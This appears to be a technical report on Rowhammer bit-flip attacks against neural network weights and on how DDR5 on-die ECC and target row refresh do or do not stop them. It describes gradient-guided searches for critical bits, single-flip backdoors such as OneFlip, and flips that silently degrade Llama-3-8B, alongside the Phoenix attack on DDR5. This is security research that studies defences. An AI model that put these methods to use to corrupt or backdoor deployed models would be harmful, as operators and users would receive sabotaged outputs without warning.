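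However, an error rate of 1% in a model with eight billion weights means hundreds of millions of flips, far more than any usable memory would produce. The experiment shows that 1% is too much, but not at what lower rate the damage begins. The vision results can't reliably establish that rate for a language model, which has a different structure and produces its output one word fragment at a time, so an early mistake affects everything after it.

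### How an attacker finds the right bits

Random flips in int8 weights do little damage because most weights matter little, and errors in different directions partly cancel out. An attacker who knows the weights can search for the few bits that matter most. Rakin and colleagues published the first such search for integer weights in 2019.

The search uses the same calculus as training. A model's loss *L* measures how wrong its outputs are, and training adjusts each weight *w* in the direction that lowers *L*. The attacker looks for changes that raise it. An int8 weight with scale factor Δ is

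w = Δ × (−128 b₇ + 64 b₆ + 32 b₅ + … + b₀)

so the slope of the loss with respect to bit *i* is

∂L/∂bᵢ = ± 2^i × Δ × ∂L/∂w

with the minus sign for the top bit only. A bit ranks high if it has a large place value and belongs to a weight to which the loss is sensitive. The sign of the slope shows whether the loss would rise if the bit went from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Since a stored bit can change in only one direction, about half the candidates are useless.

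A slope is reliable only for small changes, and flipping a high bit changes a weight a lot, so the search tests its candidates. In each round it flips the top-ranked bit of one layer, records the loss and restores the bit, then does the same for every other layer. It keeps the single flip that raised the loss most and starts the next round from the damaged model. The attacker needs the weights and a small sample of inputs (256 images for the ImageNet models), but not the training data, so these requirements are easy to meet when the weights are public.

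In simulation, 13 flips cut the int8 ResNet-18's accuracy on ImageNet from 69.5% to below 0.2%, where random guessing would get 0.1%. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 needed 11 flips, and AlexNet, an older classifier, needed 17. These are medians of five searches, and single runs varied considerably. On CIFAR-10, the successful sets for one network ranged from 6 to 22 flips. Storing the weights in 6 or 4 bits instead of 8 made no clear difference to the number of flips needed.

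Researchers disagree about where in the network the critical bits lie. Rakin and colleagues restricted the search to one layer of VGG-16, another classifier. Twenty flips in the first layer reduced its accuracy to chance, while twenty in the last left it at 85%. They argue that an early error grows as it passes through the later layers. But Yao and colleagues reduced the closely related VGG-11 to chance with three flips near the end of the network.

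Protecting the most damaging bits does not fix the problem either. Yao and colleagues ran the search on VGG-16, barred it from flipping the bits it had found, and repeated this ten times. The later searches found other bits that did nearly as much damage.

### Collapse in real memory

DeepHammer, a 2020 attack by Yao and colleagues, used actual Rowhammer flips against int8 models. The team first mapped which cells in their memory module would flip, and in which direction, then searched only among model bits that could be placed in those cells. Across twelve combinations of model and test, 2 to 24 flips reduced accuracy to roughly the level of guessing. Two flips were enough for MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier for phones.

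The restriction increases the number of flips needed. ResNet-50 took 23 flips, about twice as many as in the 2019 simulation, and ResNet-18 took 24 instead of 13. The module was also extremely vulnerable, with about 600,000 cells that flipped. When the team limited the search to one in a thousand of those cells, the attack still broke AlexNet and VGG-11 but failed on VGG-16 and ResNet-20. Flip counts from simulations are therefore best read as lower limits for an attack on real memory.

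Yao and colleagues noticed that their damaged models put almost every picture in the same class instead of classifying at random. They could control which class it was by their choice of sample images. With 18 flips, ResNet-20 assigned 99.6% of the test pictures to the class they had picked.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, extended the attack to GPU memory and floating-point weights. They found eight cells that flipped on an Nvidia A6000 with GDDR6 memory and ECC switched off. They tested four of these on five ImageNet classifiers with float16 weights, flipping one bit at a time. Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight, and the other two with fraction bits.

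| Model | Intact | One top exponent bit flipped | One fraction bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
| VGG-16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.02% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| Inception-V3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

These are worst cases because, for each cell, the team shifted the model in memory 50 times so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the lowest accuracy. Not every weight was fatal, but the exact share matters little to an attacker who can try again. With one of the exponent cells, the average loss over the five models was 20% of the original accuracy after two placements and above 99% after eight. An earlier simulation, *Terminal Brain Damage*, had found that almost half of all weights are vulnerable in this way.

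Alignment mattered much more. None of the eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit float, so the same attack did only limited damage to float32 models. Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search of the memory would find a suitable cell.

### Hidden backdoors

A collapsed model is easy to notice, and reloading the weights repairs it. A backdoor is harder to detect because the model answers normally unless the input contains a trigger, such as a small pattern in a picture, in which case it gives the answer the attacker wants. Accuracy on ordinary test data stays about the same because those data do not contain the trigger.

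Attackers have usually planted backdoors by poisoning training data. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) present what they describe as the first complete backdoor attack on a deployed classifier using real Rowhammer flips. They considered earlier simulations, which ignored hardware limits, unrealistic. Several simulated attacks on integer models had needed about 10 to 100 flips.

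Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, reduced the number of flips needed to one. Their attack, OneFlip, targets float32 classifiers and changes a weight in the last layer. That layer turns a list of detected features into a score for each class. In their example, the flip raises a weight from 0.75 to 1.5. A normal picture produces a value of 0.1 for the feature that this weight multiplies, so the flip barely changes the class score. The attacker then computes a trigger that raises the feature to 10, which adds 15 to the score when multiplied by 1.5, and the model picks the attacker's class.

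In this example, OneFlip flips the lowest exponent bit, which only doubles the weight. Flipping the top exponent bit would wreck the model, which this attacker wants to avoid. A check for abnormally large values would also miss a weight of 1.5. Over four image tests, the trigger worked 99.6% of the time on average, and normal accuracy fell by 0.06%. According to CISO2CISO, a security news site, the team demonstrated the attack on 16 GB of Samsung DDR3 memory.

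*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* presents SoleFlip, a backdoor attack that also needs a single flip but works on quantized models, which have integer weights.

Planting a backdoor in real memory is harder than these counts suggest, because hammering a row can also flip cells the attacker did not target. These stray flips hardly matter to an attacker who wants the model to collapse, but *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that a single one in an exponent bit can ruin a float32 model and expose a backdoor attack. Earlier backdoor methods did not account for all the flips that hammering causes on a given device.

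### Language models and damage that tests miss

The 2019 search also works on language models. Rahaman and colleagues re-implemented two published attacks, AttentionBreaker (2024) and SilentStriker (2025), and ran them on int8 models, simulating all the flips.

AttentionBreaker looks for weights whose sign bits matter most, using both the slope of the loss and the size of the weight. Ten flips broke Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has eight billion weights. Its perplexity rose from 10.89 to 64,978, and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 71% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It was no harder to break than Qwen2-0.5B, which has a sixteenth as many weights and fell from 45.6% to 25.8% on MMLU, also after ten flips.

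SilentStriker is designed to make a model give wrong answers in fluent text. With 160 flips, Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped from 70% to 37% on MMLU, while its perplexity rose only from 10.89 to 12.3. An operator who watches perplexity or reads a few outputs for style could easily miss the change, but rerunning MMLU would reveal it. The attack had little effect on Qwen2.5-7B, which went from 78.5% to 76%.

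Some targeted attacks can go undetected even by an accuracy test. One kind makes a classifier mistake one chosen class for another, such as one dog breed for another. In simulations on an int8 ResNet-50, Rahaman and colleagues found an average success rate of about 98% across 132 pairs of ImageNet classes. Each class makes up a thousandth of the test, so if the other classes are unaffected, total accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. Li and colleagues mention a narrower attack in which a single flip makes the model misjudge one specific input, but the attacker must also have interfered with the training.

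By the same arithmetic, bit flips could change a language model's behaviour on a narrow set of prompts and leave its exam score nearly the same. Rahaman and colleagues tested general knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, and their tests would be poorly suited to finding such a change.

### What a single-error-correcting code changes

Without ECC, one flip can make a floating-point model collapse or plant a backdoor in it. Under a SEC code, the attacker must also flip at least one other bit in the same codeword. Under SECDED, the attacker must flip at least two others, because the decoder reports two-bit errors.

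By that measure, the published attacks are less threatening than their flip counts suggest.

| Attack | Format | Flips | Result | Flips made in | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-flip attack, 2019 | int8 | 11–17 | Guessing on ImageNet | Simulation | Unrestricted |
| DeepHammer, 2020 | int8 | 2–24 | Close to guessing | Real DRAM | One per 4 KB page |
| GPUHammer, 2025 | float16 | 1 | At most 0.12% on ImageNet | Real GDDR6 | Single flip |
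| OneFlip, 2025 | float32 | 1 | Backdoor, 99.6% success | Real DRAM, by press account | Single flip |
| AttentionBreaker on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | int8 | 10 | Near guessing on MMLU | Simulation | Unrestricted |
| SilentStriker on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | int8 | 160 | Fluent text, MMLU at 37% | Simulation | Unrestricted |

None of the attacks that flipped bits in real memory put two flips in the same codeword. DeepHammer used up to 24 flips, but at most one in each 4 KB page, so no two shared a codeword of the usual (72,64) code. According to *ROBBIN*, the backdoor attack by Tol and colleagues also makes at most one flip per page. GPUHammer and OneFlip each use a single flip. A working SEC code would have corrected all of these flips.

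The teams chose isolated flips because vulnerable cells are sparse and a page rarely has several in exactly the right places, not because they had ECC in mind. *ROBBIN* cites a figure of 0.05% for the share of cells that are vulnerable. We can use this figure to estimate how much a code reduces the attacker's options, assuming that vulnerable cells are scattered independently and all flip in the required direction. A (136,128) codeword, the size used inside DDR5 chips, has 135 positions besides the wanted bit. On average 135 × 0.0005, or about 0.07, of them are vulnerable, so roughly one suitable cell in 15 has another vulnerable cell in its codeword.

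To flip three bits in a (72,64) codeword, the attacker needs two more vulnerable cells among the other 71 positions. There are 2,485 possible pairs, and both cells in a pair are vulnerable with probability 0.0005², so about one suitable cell in 1,600 has such a pair. Only about half of all triple flips go unnoticed, so SECDED leaves roughly one usable cell in 3,000. That is a large reduction, but a module with hundreds of thousands of vulnerable cells could still contain about a hundred usable ones.

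How much ECC helps depends on the number format. An attacker can make a float16 model collapse with one bad codeword, and many codewords are suitable. A (72,64) codeword holds four float16 weights, so about one in six random triples of bit flips includes a top exponent bit. Making an int8 model collapse typically takes ten or twenty chosen flips, each of which needs its own companion flips in the same codeword to get past ECC. ECC and integer weights therefore reinforce each other against collapse, but less so against a backdoor that needs only one integer weight.

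The critical bits tend to cluster. When Rahaman and colleagues let the 2019 search choose 100 bits freely in an int8 ResNet-18, up to 12 of them fell within one group of 24 neighbouring weights. If the weights are stored in order, such a group fills three (72,64) codewords, so 12 flips would put at least four in one codeword. The model therefore has plenty of targets that would defeat SECDED, but the hardware attacks have lacked memory that flips in all those places.

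Suitable memory cells may be more common than the early GPU results suggested. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte words of GDDR6, but they used such errors to take control of the system instead of altering weights.

None of the hardware attacks on weights described here used DDR5. DeepHammer and the backdoor of Tol and colleagues appeared before DDR5 was in general use, GPUHammer ran on GDDR6, and the reported OneFlip demonstration ran on DDR3. Other Rowhammer exploits have succeeded on DDR5 despite its on-die ECC, as Lin and colleagues note in *GPUThor*. An attack on weights in DDR5 would need to flip at least two bits in one on-die codeword, at least one of which matters to the model.

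## How on-die ECC works in DDR5

Every DDR5 chip has a built-in error-correcting code, even in machines sold without ECC memory. The chip stores 8 check bits with each 128 bits of data and can correct one wrong bit in the resulting 136-bit codeword. Manufacturers designed the code to handle isolated weak cells, and it works well for that. It does not reliably detect a second flip in the same codeword, and the processor gets no report when the code fails.

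### Why manufacturers added it

As DRAM cells shrink, more of them fail to hold their charge until the next refresh. *Improving Memory Reliability by Bounding DRAM Faults* (Criss, Bains and colleagues, 2020), written by engineers from Intel, Microsoft and the memory maker SK hynix, gives this as the reason for on-die ECC. Manufacturers already built spare rows and columns into each chip to replace faulty ones, but Patel explains that this becomes too expensive when single bad cells are common. A code can correct a bad cell without replacing its whole row.

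On-die ECC lets manufacturers sell more of the chips on each wafer because a chip with a few marginal cells looks fault-free from outside once the code corrects them, as Kim and colleagues describe in *Cerberus*. Bennett estimates in *Chip Guard ECC* (2023) that the code probably corrects 95% of errors over a chip's useful life.

However, on-die ECC cannot correct a further flip in a codeword where a faulty cell already holds the wrong value. If one cell in a million is faulty, about one codeword in 7,400 contains such a cell. A 16 GB model fills a billion codewords, so roughly 136,000 of them would contain a faulty cell. While that cell holds the wrong value, an attacker needs one flip in the codeword instead of two.

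Patel adds that manufacturers keep the code simple because DRAM dies are poorly suited to general logic. A ninth check bit would make the code SECDED. Other memory types have stronger on-die codes. According to Kim and colleagues, LPDDR6 has the same 6.25% check-bit overhead as DDR5, but it uses 16 check bits for 32 bytes of data, which is enough for SECDED. HBM4 uses 32 check bits for the same amount of data and can correct an aligned group of 16 wrong bits.

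### Writes, reads and scrubbing

DDR5 chips have 4, 8 or 16 data pins (written x4, x8 and x16), and each pin normally carries 16 bits per access. An x8 chip therefore transfers 128 bits per access, which is the data part of one codeword. An x4 chip transfers half of a codeword's data, and an x16 chip transfers the data of two codewords.

According to Micron's *DDR5 SDRAM Product Core Data Sheet* (2020), an x8 chip handles an ordinary write by computing eight check bits from the 128 new data bits and storing all 136 bits. It does not need to read the old contents first, and the write erases any earlier flip.

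On a read, the chip fetches all 136 bits of the codeword and flips a bit if the syndrome points to one. It then sends the data bits, but not the check bits, to the controller.

During a read, the chip corrects only the copy of the data that it sends out. Micron's data sheet says the chip "must not" write corrected data back to the array during a read, and Criss and colleagues confirm that this is a rule of the DDR5 specification. The cell keeps its wrong value, so the chip corrects the same bit again on the next read.

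Some writes replace only part of a codeword. This is normal on an x4 chip, where each write covers 64 of the 128 data bits. It also happens on x8 and x16 chips when the controller masks some bytes or sends a shortened burst. The chip must then read the whole codeword, correct any single flipped bit, merge in the new data and compute new check bits before it stores the result.

Such a partial write may also repair a flip in the half that the controller did not change. Criss and colleagues note that the chip "may or may not" write that corrected data back. If the chip does not, it must still compute the new check bits from the corrected data. Otherwise the wrong bit would become part of a valid codeword, and later reads would not detect the error.

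The other way to repair the array is error check and scrub, a DDR5 function that reads each codeword inside the chip and writes back the corrected data. *Micron® DDR5 SDRAM*, a 2019 white paper by Rooney and Koyle, explains that the controller can trigger each step by command or let the chip schedule the steps itself. A full pass is recommended to take 24 hours. A 16-gigabit chip holds about 134 million codewords, so finishing in that time means scrubbing one every 0.64 milliseconds on average. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, also describes scrubbing as a DDR5 requirement with a set average interval.

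| Operation | Data sent to the processor | Wrong bit in the array |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Corrected | Stays wrong |
| Full write | None | Overwritten by new data |
| Partial write | None | Overwritten if in the new part; otherwise may or may not be repaired |
| Error check and scrub | None | Repaired, unless write-back is off |

On-die ECC corrects single-bit flips in the data the chip returns on every read, but a read never repairs the stored bits. Scrubbing does that. Some press accounts say that on-die ECC corrects errors only on writes, which is wrong about the returned data and closer to the truth about the stored bits, though it omits scrubbing.

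This matters for model weights because a running model only reads them. A flipped weight bit can stay in the array for up to a day before the scrub reaches it, and the model will compute correctly until then as long as no other bit in the codeword flips. For rare random faults, a second flip within a day is very unlikely. But an attacker can cause the two flips in different refresh periods, since the first can still be there when the second occurs. Each refresh period lasts 32 milliseconds, so a day contains 2.7 million of them.

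Scrubbing can also add errors. Criss and colleagues describe a chip in which the cells that hold the check bits have failed and return random values. The decoder then wrongly detects errors in intact data and flips correct bits. If the chip writes these changes back, each scrub can add another wrong bit. Repeated partial writes to one half of an x4 codeword can corrupt the other half in the same way.

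They suggest using the on-die scrub only to count errors and leaving the repairs to the memory controller, which can read, correct and rewrite the data with its own ECC. On a machine without system-level ECC, the controller cannot make these repairs, so if write-back is off, a flipped weight bit stays in memory until someone reloads the model.

### When two bits flip

Eight check bits give 256 possible syndromes. Two flips in a codeword cannot produce the zero syndrome, because no two columns of *H* are equal. They also cannot produce the syndrome of either flipped bit alone, because no column is zero. Of the remaining 253 syndromes, 134 belong to the other bits of the codeword. If *H* has no special structure, a double flip therefore causes a miscorrection about 53% of the time.

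The result is slightly better for the processor because check bits never leave the chip. If both flips are in the data, 126 of the 253 syndromes point to another data bit and 8 point to a check bit.

| What the decoder does after two data flips | Share of cases | Wrong bits sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a third data bit | 50% | 3 |
| Flips a check bit | 3% | 2 |
| Finds no matching bit | 47% | 2 |

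In every row the chip delivers wrong data. Without on-die ECC it would have delivered two wrong bits. In half the cases, the decoder makes the damage worse by flipping a third. For float16 weights, one data bit in sixteen is a top exponent bit, so a double flip has about a 3% chance of making the decoder change such a bit, in addition to the chance that one of the original flips hit one.

Kim and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that about 45% of double errors turn into triple errors. This is fairly close to the result of the arithmetic above. Counting double flips that include a check bit as well, about 44% of all double flips end with three wrong data bits.

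Miscorrection is also a problem for machines that have ECC in the memory controller, because on-die ECC can turn two wrong bits into three. The controller's SECDED code would have detected two wrong bits, but it can mistake three for one. In the work that Kim and colleagues cite, it did so for about 55% of the triple errors that on-die ECC had created. The estimate in the same work is one silent corruption per 3 million accesses if one raw bit in 10,000 is wrong, which is a far higher raw error rate than working servers have today. At that rate of corruption, reading a 16 GB model once in 64-byte pieces would return about 80 wrong pieces with no error reported.

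### Keeping the damage in one place

Chip designers can choose *H* so that a miscorrection lands where system-level ECC can deal with it. This relies on many hardware faults affecting only a small region. Under the guidelines in Micron's data sheet, a "bounded" fault in an x8 chip corrupts at most 32 of the 128 data bits, all of which leave the chip through two nearby pins in the same group of four. A controller can have enough check bits to repair two pins but not the whole chip, so if on-die ECC flips a bit on a third pin, the error may become uncorrectable.

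The bounded-fault layout prevents this by dividing the data into blocks that match the likely faults. When several bits flip in one block, any extra flip must land in the same block or in the check bits. One code with this property has four blocks of 32 bits and gives each data bit an eight-bit column in *H*. All columns in a block start with the same three bits, and the other five identify the data bit within the block.

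| Block | First three bits of each column |
|---|---|
| A | 011 |
| B | 101 |
| C | 110 |
| D | 111 |
| Check bits | 100, 010, 001 or 000 |

Each check bit has a column with a single 1, such as 10000000, so no check bit shares a column with a data bit.

If two bits in block A flip, the first three bits of their columns cancel and the syndrome begins with 000. No data bit has a column that begins with 000, so the decoder either flips a check bit or finds no match. If three bits in block A flip, the syndrome begins with 011 and the decoder flips a fourth bit in block A. The controller receives damaged data in both cases, but all the damage is in one block, where a suitable system-level code can repair it.

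The layout gives no such guarantee when the flips are in different blocks. One flip in A and one in B produce a syndrome that begins with 110. Block C uses all 32 columns that begin with 110, so the decoder always flips a third bit in C. Across all pairs of data bits, this code flips a third data bit 38% of the time, compared with 50% for a code without structure. Rowhammer flips can occur anywhere in a row, so an attacker's two flips may well fall in different blocks.

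Criss and colleagues point out that errors in several check bits can also make the decoder flip any data bit, because every column of *H* is a sum of check-bit columns. In the example, flips in the check bits with columns 10000000 and 01000000 give the syndrome 11000000, which is the column of a bit in block C. The decoder then corrupts that bit, even though all 128 data cells were correct. The designer can place the check bits on separate circuits to make a shared fault less likely, but this takes up chip area.

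An earlier Micron scheme instead placed the extra flip away from the original two. In the version Rooney and Koyle described in 2019, the data sits in four quadrants. Two flips in quadrants 1 and 2 lead to a miscorrection in quadrant 3 or 4, or in an unused position, and the reverse holds for flips in 3 and 4. The aim was for the original error to still reach the system-level code as a double-bit failure. This makes sense if that code checks the two halves separately and can detect two errors in each. The later bounded-fault layout suits codes that repair a whole group of bits.

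DDR5 chips do not necessarily have the bounded-fault layout. Kim and colleagues write that DDR5 enforces it, but Micron's data sheet only suggests it for chips whose faults are bounded, and Criss and colleagues write that a vendor "may choose to implement" the features. *JEDEC Updates DDR5 Standard*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, added support for bounded faults when it revised the original specification. The data sheet seems the better guide because it states the condition explicitly. A buyer should not assume that a given module has the layout unless the manufacturer confirms it.

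### What the code leaves out

On-die ECC protects data only while it is inside the chip. On a read, the chip decodes the data before sending it, so on-die ECC cannot detect or correct errors that occur on the way to the processor. On a write, the chip computes the check bits after the data arrives. If a bit changed on the way in, the chip stores a valid codeword for the wrong data.

DDR5 has a separate checksum for the bus. According to Micron, the system can switch it on for reads, writes or both. For writes, the controller sends eight checksum bits with every 64 bits of data, and the chip raises an alert if they do not match the data, so the controller can resend it. The checksum detects every single-bit and double-bit error in the transfer, but it does not detect bits that flip later in the memory cells.

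A code that corrects one bit also cannot correct larger faults in the chip. Some of these faults, such as the failure of a shared driver, may stay within a block. Criss and colleagues note that others, such as the failure of an entire row or bank, corrupt all the data that the chip delivers and cannot be bounded.

The third omission is that a DDR5 chip sends no signal when its on-die ECC corrects an error or detects one that it cannot correct. In the 47% of double flips where the syndrome matches no bit, the decoder detects the error, but the processor receives the data with no warning. HBM4 has a pin that provides limited error reporting.

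The scrub function is a partial substitute for a log of each corrected error. After each full pass, the chip reports how many errors it corrected and which row had the most, if the counts exceed set thresholds. An operator can use this report to spot a failing chip, but it gives less early warning than a log would. It also does not show which weights were wrong or whether the model used them, and because it comes once a day, it is little use for stopping an attack in progress.

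Researchers have proposed ways to give the memory controller more information about errors inside the chip. Kim and colleagues describe XED, in which the chip sends a special word when it detects an error, and DUO, in which the chip sends the controller its check bits for use in a stronger code. In *HARP*, Patel and colleagues propose a read mode that bypasses the correction and returns the raw data bits. Commercial concerns are part of the obstacle. Kim and colleagues explain that manufacturers hide internal errors to protect their products' reputation for quality, and that exposing them raises questions about warranties and liability.

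### On-die ECC and ECC modules

A DDR5 module sold without ECC still has on-die ECC, so buyers often confuse on-die ECC with an ECC module. With an ECC module, the memory controller computes check bits and stores them in extra memory chips on the module. According to MemTest86's *ECC Technical Details*, this also requires ECC logic in the controller and extra lines on the memory bus. A processor without that logic cannot use the extra chips.

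Counting the chips usually shows whether a module is an ECC module. A DDR5 module has two independent sub-channels, each with 32 data lines, and an ECC module commonly adds eight lines to each. With x8 chips, a module without ECC therefore has eight chips and an ECC module has ten, or twice as many if the module has two sets of chips.

Criss and colleagues compare three kinds of ECC module, named after the number and width of the chips in each sub-channel.

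| Module | Data chips | Check chips | Extra storage | Damage from one chip that the controller can repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ECC, x8 chips | 4 | 0 | None | None |
| 5x8 | 4 | 1 | 25% | Up to half of its pins |
| 9x4 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | Up to half of its pins |
| 10x4 | 8 | 2 | 25% | All of it |

The repair column shows what a suitable controller code can achieve, but some controllers use plain SECDED instead. Bounded faults matter most for modules with one check chip. Criss and colleagues report that cloud companies are moving to wider chips to save money and power, even though a 5x8 module cannot recover from the loss of a whole chip.

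System-level ECC also catches errors on the bus, because the controller checks the data after they arrive. An article by the chip-design company Synopsys in Semiconductor Engineering therefore recommends using both kinds of ECC. On-die ECC removes isolated flips before they reach the controller, so the controller's code is free to handle larger failures. Kim and colleagues put the combined storage overhead at 32.8% for a server with 10x4 modules.

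When two bits flip in one chip's codeword, the on-die decoder may flip a third. On a module without module-level ECC, the model receives the two or three wrong bits and the machine logs nothing. On a 10x4 module with a code that can repair a whole chip, the controller restores the data in either case, because all the wrong bits come from the same chip.

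## Rowhammer tests on DDR5 memory with on-die ECC

On-die ECC does not stop Rowhammer on DDR5. In 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and Google reported bit flips on all 15 DDR5 modules it tested in an ordinary desktop computer, and used such flips to take control of the machine. Both on-die ECC and target row refresh (TRR), an in-chip defence that refreshes rows that appear to be under attack, were active throughout. DDR5 is still much harder to attack than DDR4, but most of the difference seems to come from TRR and little from on-die ECC.

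### Early evidence from LPDDR4

The earliest evidence comes from *Revisiting RowHammer* (2020), in which Kim and colleagues tested 520 LPDDR4 chips whose on-die ECC they could not switch off. The most vulnerable chip in the study was one of these, and it had its first bit flip after 4,800 activations of each neighbouring row.

If the code in those chips corrects one flip per codeword, as the DDR5 code does, every flip the team saw came from a codeword with at least two flipped cells. The first cells probably flipped well before the count reached 4,800. We cannot tell from this test how much the code helped, because the team could not measure the same chips without it.

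### One DDR5 module in ten

The first bit flips on DDR5 came four years later. *ZenHammer* (Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues, 2024) adapted Rowhammer to AMD Zen processors, which earlier attacks had not covered. On DDR4, the attack worked on seven of ten modules with one generation of processor and on six with the next. On DDR5, it worked on one of ten modules, which dated from 2021.

That was a surprisingly poor result for the attacker. As Jattke (2025), in *System-Level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, points out, an earlier attack with similar access patterns had caused flips on all 40 of the DDR4 modules in its test. DDR5 differs from DDR4 in several ways that could explain the gap:

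- the cells themselves might be sturdier;
- on-die ECC might hide the flips;
- the standard refreshes each row every 32 milliseconds instead of every 64;
- the processor can send a new command, refresh management, that gives the chip extra time to refresh threatened rows;
- TRR might have improved.

Jattke's thesis rules out refresh management. He and his colleagues recorded the traffic between processor and memory on three Intel and AMD platforms, and none of the processors sent a refresh management command.

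### Hammering with refresh switched off

To test the cells, researchers need to disable TRR. TRR works during ordinary refresh commands, so blocking those commands disables it too. Desktop processors offer no setting to block them, so Gloor, Jattke and Razavi, in *REFault*, built an adapter that sits between the motherboard and the memory module. For a few milliseconds at a time, the adapter changes one signal so that the module receives each refresh command as a different and mostly harmless command.

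Gloor and colleagues measured two 16 GB DDR5 modules from 2022, one with Samsung chips and one with Micron. Both showed their first bit flip after about 16,000 activations of each neighbouring row. The averages over the tested rows were 22,000 for Samsung and 21,000 for Micron. The minimum is within the range for DDR4 in the 2020 study, so the cells in these DDR5 modules were no harder to flip. The team concludes that DDR5's resistance to Rowhammer comes from improved defences rather than from the DRAM cells.

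On-die ECC was running during this test, although the conclusion is stated only in terms of the cells. The code would have hidden any single flip in a codeword, so the count of 16,000 reflects the cells and the code together, and the cells alone are probably weaker than it suggests. Even with on-die ECC, DDR5 was not clearly more resistant than DDR4, which has no such code.

The team tested only 128 rows per module, which took about 54 hours for each module, and other rows may well be weaker. Most attempts ended in a crash because the computer was losing refresh commands. On modules from the third large manufacturer, the team saw no flips, even after 90,000 activations. However, the adapter only allowed them to hammer one of the two neighbouring rows on these modules, which is much less effective. Jattke leaves open whether the set-up prevented flips or the threshold was simply higher than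 90,000, perhaps because of on-die ECC.

### How Phoenix got past TRR

The ETH Zurich and Google team next attacked modules from SK Hynix, the third large manufacturer. They named the attack Phoenix, disclosed it in September 2025 and published the paper at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026. Jattke's thesis contains the full paper as a chapter.

The team first had to find out which rows TRR monitors and when. They used a test board that sends commands directly to the memory, without a normal processor. They stopped the ordinary refresh of selected rows, hammered the neighboring rows, and later checked which of the selected rows had kept their data, since TRR must have refreshed those rows.

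In one module, TRR's pattern repeated every 128 refresh commands, and in another every 2,608. Earlier attack tools had assumed a cycle of 16. Within the long cycles, TRR checked some intervals often and others hardly at all, so an attack that hammers only in the rarely checked intervals mostly avoids it. Every SK Hynix module the team had, ten for servers and fifteen for desktops, used one of these two designs, and each was vulnerable to exactly one of the two matching attacks.

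The modules with the longer cycle also had the weaker cells. Among the ten server modules, the three with the 2,608-command design flipped after about 52,000 activations on average, and the other seven after 94,000 to 114,000. These counts seem to include the activations of both neighbours, so they are not directly comparable with those from REFault. SK Hynix may have given its weaker chips the more elaborate defence, though the thesis does not say so.

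On the test board, the researchers control every refresh command. A program on a desktop can only detect a refresh from slower memory responses, and it sometimes misses one. With the method from *ZenHammer*, a single miss puts the rest of the attack out of sync with the refreshes, and TRR then detects it. Jattke calculates that about one attempt in 592,000 would stay in sync long enough.

Phoenix corrects for missed refreshes by recording the time of each refresh it detects. If the gap since the last one is too long, the program skips ahead to the right place. The team checked this with an oscilloscope on the memory bus. At two hammering speeds, the program missed 9 and 58 refreshes and corrected for all of them.

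### Flips on all fifteen modules

Meyer and colleagues ran the desktop test on 15 SK Hynix modules made between December 2021 and December 2024, using a computer with an AMD Ryzen 7 7700X processor and default settings. *ZenHammer* had found no bit flips on any of these modules, but they report that Phoenix caused flips on all of them.

The team hammered 256 MB of each module, spending one second on each row, and counted the wrong bits that reached the processor. The attack on the shorter TRR cycle produced an average of 13,050 wrong bits per module, and the attack on the longer cycle produced 4,989. The counts varied widely between modules, from 43 to 30,969.

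All of these flips remained after on-die ECC correction. The decoder introduced some of them, since it often changes a third bit when two are wrong. If each failed codeword delivered two or three wrong bits, the average of 13,050 flips corresponds to between 4,350 and 6,525 failed codewords, out of nearly 17 million in 256 MB.

Jattke then simulated three known attacks with the measured flips. Each needs a flip in a different kind of data.

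| What the attacker corrupts | Modules with a suitable flip | Average time to find one |
|---|---|---|
| Page table, the system's map of memory | 15 of 15 | 2 min 36 s |
| Cryptographic key of another virtual machine | 11 of 15 | 6 min 20 s |
| Program that grants administrator rights | 5 of 15 | about 37 min |

Fewer modules produce a suitable flip when the attack requires a more specific one. The search covered only 256 MB, so an attacker willing to search more memory would probably find suitable flips on more modules.

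The team carried out the page-table attack in practice. A page table records which part of physical memory each program may use, and one wrong bit there can give a program access to the operating system's memory. Ten successful runs took between 109 seconds and about 17 minutes, averaging 5 minutes and 19 seconds. Each gave an ordinary user's program full control of the computer.

These runs used the module with only 43 visible flips. This is the most worrying detail in the thesis, because a module can be unsafe even when TRR and on-die ECC together stop nearly all bit flips.

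On-die ECC made the attack harder because two cells in a codeword have to flip instead of one. Whether they can flip depends on the data or check bits they hold, so a flip found with one set of data may not recur with another. Without on-die ECC, a weak cell that flipped under the attacker's data will usually flip again under the victim's. To find flips that would recur, the team searched with data that resembled a real page-table entry, so that the chip would compute similar check bits.

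### Why correcting one flip is not enough

A rough calculation shows how a code can correct most flips and still leave a module open to attack. On a typical 16 GB module in the tests, a row holds 4 KB of data, stored as 256 codewords of 136 bits. Suppose hammering flips each cell in the row independently, with the same small probability.

| Cells that flip | Flips per row before correction | Codewords per row with two or more flips | Rows with at least one such codeword |
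|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 3.5 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.05% | 17 | 0.6 | 43% |
| 0.1% | 35 | 2.1 | 88% |

In the middle row of the table, on-die ECC corrects more than 90% of the flips, but at least one codeword still fails in 43% of memory rows. An attacker can search many rows and needs only one that is suitable. On-die ECC may do somewhat worse in practice because Rowhammer flips are not independent.

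Errors can also accumulate over time, because reads do not correct a wrong bit in the array and the daily scrub comes far too late to repair it. A cell does not always flip at the same activation count, so a second cell in the codeword that barely holds its value in the first refresh period may flip in the next.

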